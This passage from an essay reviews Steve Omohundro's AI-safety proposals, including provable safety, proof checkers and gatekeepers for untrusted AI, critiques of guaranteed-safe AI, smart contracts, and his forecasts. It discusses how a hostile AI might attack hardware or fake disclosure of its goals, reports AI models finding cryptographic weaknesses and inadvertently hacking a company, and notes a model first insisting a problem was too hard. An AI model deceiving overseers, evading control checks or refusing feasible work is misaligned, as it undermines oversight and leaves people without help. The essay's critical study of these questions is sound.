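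His analysis of conflict gives another reason to act early. An attacker with a large enough multiple of its opponent's resources can overwhelm each small part of the opponent separately. If its advantage is smaller, it may fail for a long time, because the defender can spread out, act unpredictably and make the attacker waste resources on tracking it. The systems that enforce the law therefore need several times the resources of a harmful system. Omohundro didn't know how many times, but suppose the answer is five, and every resource belongs to one side or the other. Once the harmful system holds more than a sixth of the total, the enforcers have less than five times its resources and can no longer be sure of defeating it.

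The enforcers might also bargain with a destructive system, an idea Omohundro credited to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A destructive system that was unsure of its survival might agree to spare a protected zone in return for a better chance of destroying things elsewhere. The two sides would replace themselves with one new system that served both goals. Omohundro thought the changeover would be very dangerous, with many opportunities for deception.

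Omohundro thought that catching harmful systems early would probably require "pervasive surveillance", which he wanted to balance against freedom. He hoped that AI could watch for precisely defined kinds of dangerous behaviour and provably keep everything else private. That would be much better than recording everything, but a government that controlled the definition could widen it. The proof would not prevent this, because it would show only that the system followed the definition.

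### What proofs leave uncovered

A proof about a model applies to the real world only if the model is accurate. In June 1996 a $500 million Ariane 5 rocket exploded shortly after takeoff because a 64-bit number in its software was too large to convert to 16 bits. Omohundro cited this as an example of bad software. But the code came from the earlier Ariane 4, whose flight path never made the number too large, so engineers could have proved the code safe for that rocket without preventing the Ariane 5 explosion.

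Omohundro accepted this limit from the start and wanted hardware that engineers could model more accurately. He also accepted that proofs about physical machines can only bound the probability of failure, since a cosmic ray can change a bit in memory. Redundancy lowers that probability. The early computer Univac I did every calculation on two separate units and compared the results. If each unit independently makes one error in a million calculations, both go wrong at once only about once in a trillion. But that estimate no longer holds if an adversary finds a way to disturb both units together.

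*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes a broader doubt from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought a revision of physics might make a safety proof irrelevant. Omohundro has since replied to similar doubts that known physics already covers everything in ordinary experience. He may be right, but people who know the basic equations still can't use them to calculate what a new virus will do to a human body.

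Other critics appeal to results in logic. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor disprovable. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Omohundro replied in *Logic for Safety* (2015) that these statements and programs are "abstruse constructions that we never want to use in engineering". Engineers can design a program so that its safety can be proved, and refuse to run any program without such a proof, so they don't have to judge every possible program. This means rejecting some safe programs, which makes the approach less useful without making it less safe.

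The same dispute came up again when a paper by Alfonseca and colleagues argued that nobody can guarantee that a sufficiently complex AI won't act unsafely. Press reports said the paper had ruled out building complex AI without unintended consequences. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objected that this claim would also undermine the well-established field of formal verification. Omohundro's reply seems right here, and the undecidability objection is weaker than the objection about models.

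A related problem arises when one AI system approves another. Suppose a system acts only on what it can prove safe, and is designing a successor that uses the same axioms. To trust the successor in general, it would have to prove that whatever those axioms prove is true. A theorem of Martin Löb implies that a consistent system of this kind can't prove that about itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

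An outside checker avoids much of the problem. S1 can prove that S2 stays within its energy budget without proving that S2 reasons soundly, just as the proof about the 100 units didn't depend on how the program chose its actions. If S2's actions need individual approval, S2 can send the checker a proof for each one. People trust the checker's axioms for the same reasons they trust ordinary mathematics, and no machine has to prove them sound. The problem returns if people remove the checker and let each system approve its successors by its own reasoning.

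The hardest problem is to say what "safe" means. In *Formal Methods for AI Safety*, Omohundro (2015) acknowledged that this is harder for advanced systems that deal directly with the world than for the first ones, and promised to present approaches later. Nobody has a formula for harm that could be written into a specification the way a numerical energy budget can. In the 2012 chapter, he explained why maximising the sum of everyone's utility, an obvious candidate, fails. A system with that goal may prefer a vast population whose lives are barely worth living to a smaller, very happy one, a result that the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Scaffolding gives people more time and better tools for this problem, but when S1 proposes a model of human values, people will still have to judge whether it is right, because there is no agreed statement to check it against.

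### The 2023 proposal and its critics

Omohundro returned to the plan with Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful hardware run only proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets a stated specification. People would write the specification with help from AI. AI could write the program and the proof, but not the proof checker. To stop a terrorist who wanted to release a virus, Tegmark and Omohundro would make AI chips, DNA synthesisers and drones each require a proof of safety to operate.

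The proposal uses the fact that proofs are much easier to check than to find. If a proof has 40 steps with two choices at each, there are 2^40, or about a trillion, candidates. If the searcher can split it into two independent halves of 20 steps, there are only about two million. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to become very good at this kind of search.

Tegmark and Omohundro intended the proofs to work even if the AI that wrote them was hostile. In the journal article, Omohundro had warned against relying on constraints that a system wants to break. But by March 2014, in the slides for *Positive Artificial Intelligence*, he was considering an arrangement in which untrusted systems can act only through trusted proxies, which require proofs of safety and legality. The 2023 proposal extends this idea to most of the world's important hardware. It therefore relies heavily on the hardware models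 that Omohundro had expected a hostile system to attack, and they list tamper-proof hardware among the problems still to solve.

They also argued that their approach is the only path to controllable AI. They reasoned that because computers have finitely many states, a safety property with no proof can be violated in some way, and a powerful AI may find it. This is correct for a fully specified machine, but a proof may exist and be far too long to find. A machine with 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, far too many to check one by one.

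*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) put this and similar proposals into a common framework. Omohundro was one of its 17 authors, along with Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The framework requires a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in the model.

Andrew Dickson criticised both papers in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* in August 2024. Engineers had used formal methods to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would then cut the failure rate only from 50% to 40%. Proving DNA safe for people is much harder. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes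 in the life of a very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells that are more complicated. Even with a valid proof about a DNA synthesiser, a buyer would have to inspect the machine to check that it matched the design.

Omohundro replied that engineers already build reliable bridges from tested models and design rules, and that AI could prove that a new bridge follows those rules. That would be useful, but the rules were written for engineers who want their bridges to stand. Martinez Suñe said that guaranteed-safe AI doesn't require a zero failure rate, because a specification can set a maximum probability of harm. That answers the criticism that the approach promises certainty, though engineers would still need a good enough model to calculate the probability. One reader objected that Dickson had attacked an overly ambitious version, since Dalrymple and colleagues had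 suggested synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Engineers can specify that narrower requirement, but it doesn't cover pathogens missing from the list. Tegmark and Omohundro had also asked for the broader guarantee.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, raised further problems in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Even a small language model has billions of parameters, far too many for verification tools to handle usefully. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped to extract what such models have learned and turn it into ordinary code, but Hatfield-Dodds doubts that this code could compete with machine learning on the tasks machine learning does best. Omohundro has agreed that directly verifying the largest models is unlikely to be practical, and now emphasises gatekeepers that check the models' actions.

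In early 2025, a co-author of the 2024 paper answered Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. In the comments, one critic asked how anyone could specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology. Another reader doubted most of the programme but thought AI could help make software more secure. This seems the most promising use, because engineers can often state the requirement exactly, for example that nobody gets into a computer without valid credentials.

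### Proofs written by AI

AI has since become much better at finding proofs. When Tegmark and Omohundro wrote their paper, the best result they could cite was a system that proved 82.6% of a set of theorems people had already proved. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. This algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for the proof checker Lean.

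This strongly supports Omohundro's premise that AI can find difficult proofs and people can check them without trusting the AI. It makes the early stages of his plan more practical, since proofs about large programs used to take experts years. But mathematicians had already agreed on exactly what VP ≠ VNP means, and its truth doesn't depend on how a chip or a human body behaves. For most of the harms Omohundro feared, engineers still have neither an exact statement of what to prove nor a model accurate enough to prove it in.

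## His advice on cryptography and law, and how his forecasts turned out

Omohundro never expected proofs alone to make AI safe. He also wanted laws, contracts and economic incentives for machines, and from 2014 he promoted cryptography and smart contracts as ways to enforce them. He seldom withdrew earlier advice, and much of what looks new in his 2014 and 2015 talks is already in older slides.

### Rules for machines

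Omohundro's legal ideas predate both Ethereum's smart contracts and Bitcoin's rise. In *Creating a Cooperative Future*, Omohundro (2009) called for social contracts that participants enforce themselves and that withstand malicious members, collusion and deception. His example was driving on the right. Either side would work, but once everyone else keeps right, nobody gains by switching.

Omohundro (2011), in *Rationally-Shaped Minds*, already combined formal methods with the staged plan, and wanted the first safe systems to help design such contracts for a society of people and machines. He drew on the game theorist Abraham Neyman's work on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating although both do better if both cooperate. If two rational players know they will play exactly 100 rounds, each has a reason to cheat in the last round, and therefore in the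 99th, and so on back to the first. Neyman showed that simple machines with too little memory to count the rounds can keep cooperating. The result is neat but a shaky basis for policy, because a machine that improves itself, as Omohundro expected, would soon be able to count the rounds.

In slides from the same summer, *Design Principles for Safe AGI*, Omohundro (2011) sorted the means of control into external forces such as policing, internal constraints such as proven limits, and internal preferences, meaning the choice of utility function. His March 2014 terms "Utility Design" and "Accountability Engineering" were therefore mostly new names for an old distinction between a machine's goals and the law outside it. The new idea was "Accountable AI", in which an advanced system must prove that an action is justified before taking it.

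He also wanted contracts to include an agent's effects on other people. Suppose a delivery robot earns its owner an extra $10 by taking a short cut that costs the neighbours $15 in lost sleep. If the contract charges the owner $15, the owner would lose $5 on the short cut, so the robot takes the longer route. This works even if the robot isn't designed to value the neighbours' sleep, but someone has to put a price on that sleep.

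### Smart contracts and liability

*Cryptocurrencies, Smart Contracts, and Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2014), a newsletter article for AI researchers, explained how the new currencies work. A digital signature shows that the owner of a coin authorised a payment, but it doesn't stop the owner from spending the coin twice. Bitcoin prevents this with a shared record of every payment, the blockchain. Computers that add to the record must do demanding calculations, so someone who pretends to be a thousand participants gains no influence without doing the extra computation. Ethereum, a newer network, runs smart contracts on a similar record.

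Omohundro called smart contracts a natural way to impose legal and safety limits on AI. For instance, an automated market could collect the right taxes on every sale. AI would also help run the contracts, since one that insures farmers against bad weather must interpret sensor data and decide when to pay.

A smart contract can directly control only what is on its network, so it is better suited to controlling payments than to preventing physical harm. If a company locks $1 million into a contract that compensates anyone its robots injure, the contract can pay a victim without a court case. But it depends on a truthful report of the injury, and it can't physically stop the robot.

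Omohundro's confidence varied. He told the technology publisher O'Reilly that blockchain showed the potential to be "powerful enough to regulate AI systems". In April 2015 he said that smart contracts "will be a key component" in governing autonomous technology, but in September he told lawyers that they were only a possible component and that many more ideas were needed. He may have become slightly less confident, or he may just have been tactful with an audience of lawyers.

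That spring he had begun to ask who is liable when a machine breaks the law. *Cryptocurrencies, Smart Contracts, and the Future of Economic Interaction* (Omohundro, 2015) and a talk he gave at Stanford a few weeks earlier raised some of the difficulties. In one case, a Swiss artist had built a program that bought random, possibly illegal goods on the darknet, and the authorities seized its hardware. In September Omohundro asked the lawyers a harder question, whether someone who builds an AI that builds a harmful robot is liable, as someone who builds the robot directly would be. He didn't answer it, but he called for new rules that reward safe behaviour.

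Omohundro also warned about anonymous drones and online bots. Anonymity weakens any law that works by deterrence. If a theft brings in $100, the fine is $400 and the police trace half of all thefts, the expected fine is $200 and stealing doesn't pay. When they trace only one in ten, the expected fine falls to $40 and theft becomes profitable. Cryptocurrencies can make tracing harder. *AI, Robotics, and Smart Contracts*, his IBM slides, listed assassination markets and extortion by automated organisations among the legal challenges. His list of infrastructure to build included "trusted identity", which would help but would also take away some of the privacy he wanted to protect.

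In April 2015 he had asked whether society could live with contracts that nobody can reverse. An investment fund's loss of $56 million in 2016 partly answered that question. The fund's contract sent out a withdrawal before reducing the investor's balance, so an attacker's program could request the same money again. Most Ethereum users then adopted a change that let investors recover their money, which showed that the contract could be reversed if enough people agreed.

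When Omohundro cited the loss that August, he called for "new principles of security" but didn't give up on smart contracts. His older advice on formal methods fits this case well because a contract is a short program, and engineers can state a requirement like "nobody withdraws more than their balance" exactly and prove that the program meets it.

### The Edge contributions

Omohundro brings much of this advice together in his essay for Edge's 2015 question about machines that think. He worries that arms races in drones, trading and cyber defence will lead people to deploy systems too early, and repeats his warning that someone could easily give a helpful system harmful goals. He calls for provably secure software, machines with human values, and a legal and economic framework for them. He writes that our species outlived at least 26 other human species because it found ways to limit individual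 drives and cooperate. He offers no evidence for this explanation, and Neanderthals also hunted in groups.

In *Deep Learning, Semantics, And Society*, his answer to the 2016 question about the most interesting recent scientific news, Omohundro chose deep learning. He was struck by networks that turn words into lists of numbers and can then do sums such as "King - Man + Woman = Queen". A toy version needs only two numbers, one for royalty and one for maleness. King is (1, 1), man is (0, 1) and woman is (0, 0), so the sum gives (1, 0), a royal who isn't male. Real networks use many more numbers and learn them from which words appear near each other. Omohundro expected the next networks to build models of the world and reason about the best action. As in his 2012 chapter, he warned people to choose the goals of such systems very carefully.

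In *Costly Signalling*, Omohundro (2017) explained why people and animals waste resources to prove something about themselves. A signal is reliable if faking it costs more than the faker expects to gain. Suppose a degree raises someone's lifetime pay by $50,000, and getting it costs a good worker $30,000 in effort and a bad one $70,000. Only good workers will get one, so employers can trust the degree even if the subject is useless. Bitcoin mining keeps its participants honest in a similar way, and used about a gigawatt of electricity at the time.

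He hoped that technology could replace such waste with direct disclosure, and wrote that well-designed AI systems "can reliably reveal what's actually on their minds". He didn't describe how to design one. A system with something to hide would have a reason to fake the disclosure, which is the problem that costly signals solve.

For its final annual question, in 2018, Edge asked contributors for a last question of their own. Omohundro's was "How did our sense of mathematical beauty arise?" In *Final Edge Question*, he writes that this sense of which abstract ideas are valuable seems rather disconnected from ordinary evolutionary pressures. He drew no advice about AI from the question.

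### Could the universe find a 500-bit key?

In the 2015 essay, Omohundro also replies to people who fear that nobody could control a very intelligent machine. He points out that such a machine must still obey physics and mathematics. Even the entire universe, working as a quantum computer since the big bang, could not have discovered a 500-bit key.

He had given the reasoning on Self-Aware Systems in September 2014. A 500-bit key is a string of 500 zeros and ones, so there are 2^500 possible keys, or about 3 × 10^150. The visible universe could have performed at most 10^122 operations. If each operation had tested one key, the universe would have tested about one in 3 × 10^28.

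The limit on operations comes from the physicist Seth Lloyd. A system's energy limits how fast it can change state, so the energy and age of the visible universe together limit how much it can have computed. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd estimated roughly 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits. In *The Computational Universe* (2002), he put the number of operations nearer 10^122, a small difference for such estimates.

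But a quantum computer can find a key in far fewer evaluations by using Grover's algorithm, a search method from 1996. The algorithm starts with all the candidates weighted equally and shifts weight towards the right one with each evaluation. It finds one item among N in about (π/4)√N evaluations. For a million candidates, that is about 785, while an ordinary search needs half a million on average. In *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal*, Zalka (2008) proved that no quantum method can do better if it can only test candidates. *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm* (2026) still starts from that result.

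For a 500-bit key the formula gives

$$\frac{\pi}{4}\sqrt{2^{500}}=\frac{\pi}{4}\times 2^{250}\approx 1.4\times 10^{75}$$

evaluations. That is far below 10^122, so Omohundro's claim fails as he stated it. For the search to need more than 10^122 evaluations, the key would have to be longer than about 810 bits.

His conclusion might still hold for another reason, which he didn't discuss. Zalka also proved that dividing a quantum search among machines is inefficient, so that 100 machines finish only ten times sooner than one. Omohundro's figures of 10^122 operations and 10^92 bits allow 10^30 operations per bit. Suppose the universe consisted of 500-bit machines, just big enough to hold a key, and testing a key took only one operation per bit. The 2 × 10^89 machines could make 10^30 tests each, and together they could search only about a tenth of the keys. Real tests take many more operations,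 so the machines would fall further short. On the other hand, Lloyd's speed limit allows the same energy to drive fewer, faster machines, which would search more efficiently.

Even a quantum computer making 10^24 evaluations a second would need more than 10^33 times the age of the universe to find a 500-bit key by brute force.

### Mathematical shortcuts

Attackers rarely use brute force if they can avoid it. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10^26 possible keys, yet puzzle solvers break it by hand by counting how often each letter occurs. Omohundro limited his 2014 claim to systems that "require brute force searching", but nobody has proved that the widely used ciphers require it.

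Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two shortcuts for attacking cryptographic systems, both found by the model Claude Mythos Preview. The first applies to HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to resist quantum computers, which had survived two years of expert review. In about 60 hours, and for roughly $100,000, Claude found an unexploited symmetry in HAWK's mathematics. For the smallest version, this cut the expected work of an attack from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The second shortcut speeds up an attack on a weakened form of the standard cipher AES, with 7 of its 10 rounds, by a factor of 200 to 800, but does not threaten the full cipher.

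Claude took about a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident that it worked. The cryptography blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains why some results are easier to check than others. If an attack takes only a few hours, anyone can run it and see whether it recovers the key. For a subtle speed-up, a computer-checked proof can help, but human experts often still have to make sure that it proves the right theorem, which is also a weak point in Omohundro's plan for proven safety.

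On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography that the internet uses. They withheld the details but said the weaknesses were in "the underlying mathematics". The US government's new post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics and aren't affected. Omohundro's 2015 essay listed post-quantum cryptography among the promising tools, and that advice looks good now. His argument from the size of the universe doesn't rule out a discovery of this kind, however long the key.

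Even perfect encryption protects only part of a system. Omohundro said at Stanford in March 2015 that the best encryption in the world is useless if a camera watches you type your password.

### How his forecasts turned out

In a July 2011 interview, Omohundro mentioned Ben Goertzel's forecast that $25 million could produce human-level AI by 2023, but said he didn't feel comfortable making such predictions. By February 2013, he expected "very powerful autonomous systems within the next decade or so" because of military and economic competition and cheaper computing.

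He gave no probability and no test for "very powerful". Ten years later, in February 2023, the best-known AI systems were chatbots that mostly answered questions. By 2026, Claude could work on the AES problem for three days with three substantive prompts from a researcher. So he was right about the direction, but his date was somewhat early unless "or so" covers three more years.

He also wrote in 2013 that autonomous systems had the potential to find more sophisticated security holes than human attackers do. This forecast has held up very well. Claude has found flaws in almost every piece of software that Anthropic pointed it at, including several major encryption libraries. The HAWK attack is stronger evidence, because experts had reviewed the design for two years and missed the weakness. HAWK isn't in use yet, so the attack put nobody's data at risk.

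Omohundro added that autonomous systems would probably cause "enormous damage" if they had access to the internet of the time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. That is the kind of accident he feared, though one breach is far less than enormous damage. His forecast did not account for defenders using the same technology to find and fix weaknesses, as they now do.

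In the 2015 essay he predicted that the next generation of AI would write and improve its own software, and would probably "self-improve rapidly". The first prediction has come true, at least in small ways. Claude wrote the software that tested its HAWK attack from start to finish. During the AES work, Claude at first insisted that the problem was too hard. After one message from a researcher, it rewrote the software that organised its own work, then began to find new ideas. But it needed that prompt, and the model itself did not change. The prediction of rapid self-improvement is hard to judge because Omohundro gave no date for the "next generation" and did not say what rate would count as rapid.

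His forecast for smart contracts was less accurate. He told O'Reilly that AI, cryptocurrencies and smart contracts would come together "in the next couple of years". Smart contracts have not become a key component in governing AI. When Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses, they used older methods, restricting access to the findings, tightening security around their models and consulting the US government.

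Omohundro's most precise forecast was that AI and robotics would create more than $50 trillion of value by 2025. The 2015 essay attributed this prediction to McKinsey, the consulting firm, but his blog post that August shows that he had worked out the total himself. He picked five of the technologies whose annual impact in 2025 McKinsey had estimated. He then assumed that each one's impact would grow in a straight line from zero in 2015, which makes the ten-year total five times the 2025 value.

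| Technology | Annual impact in 2025, $ trillion | Ten-year total, $ trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Automation of knowledge work | 5.2–6.7 | 26–33.5 |
| Internet of things | 2.7–6.2 | 13.5–31 |
| Advanced robotics | 1.7–4.5 | 8.5–22.5 |
| Autonomous vehicles | 0.2–1.9 | 1–9.5 |
| 3D printing | 0.2–0.6 | 1–3 |
| Total | 10–19.9 | 50–99.5 |

Omohundro used the low end, $50 trillion, to allow for the approximations. But more than a quarter of that comes from connected devices and 3D printing, much of which involves no AI, and without them the low end is $35.5 trillion. The categories may also overlap, since a self-driving delivery van could count as a vehicle, a robot and a connected device. His IBM slides gave $10 trillion by 2025 for self-driving vehicles alone, more than the top of the range in the table.

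The estimate also depends on assuming straight-line growth. If the annual value had instead started at $0.1 trillion and grown at a steady percentage rate to $10 trillion, the ten-year total would be about $21 trillion. Omohundro acknowledged that real growth might follow such a curve, but thought that leaving out the value already being created in 2015 would partly offset the difference.

The forecast is still difficult to check, even though 2025 has passed. National statistics don't record the value created by these five technologies as a group, and to estimate it, economists would have to work out what people would have produced without them.
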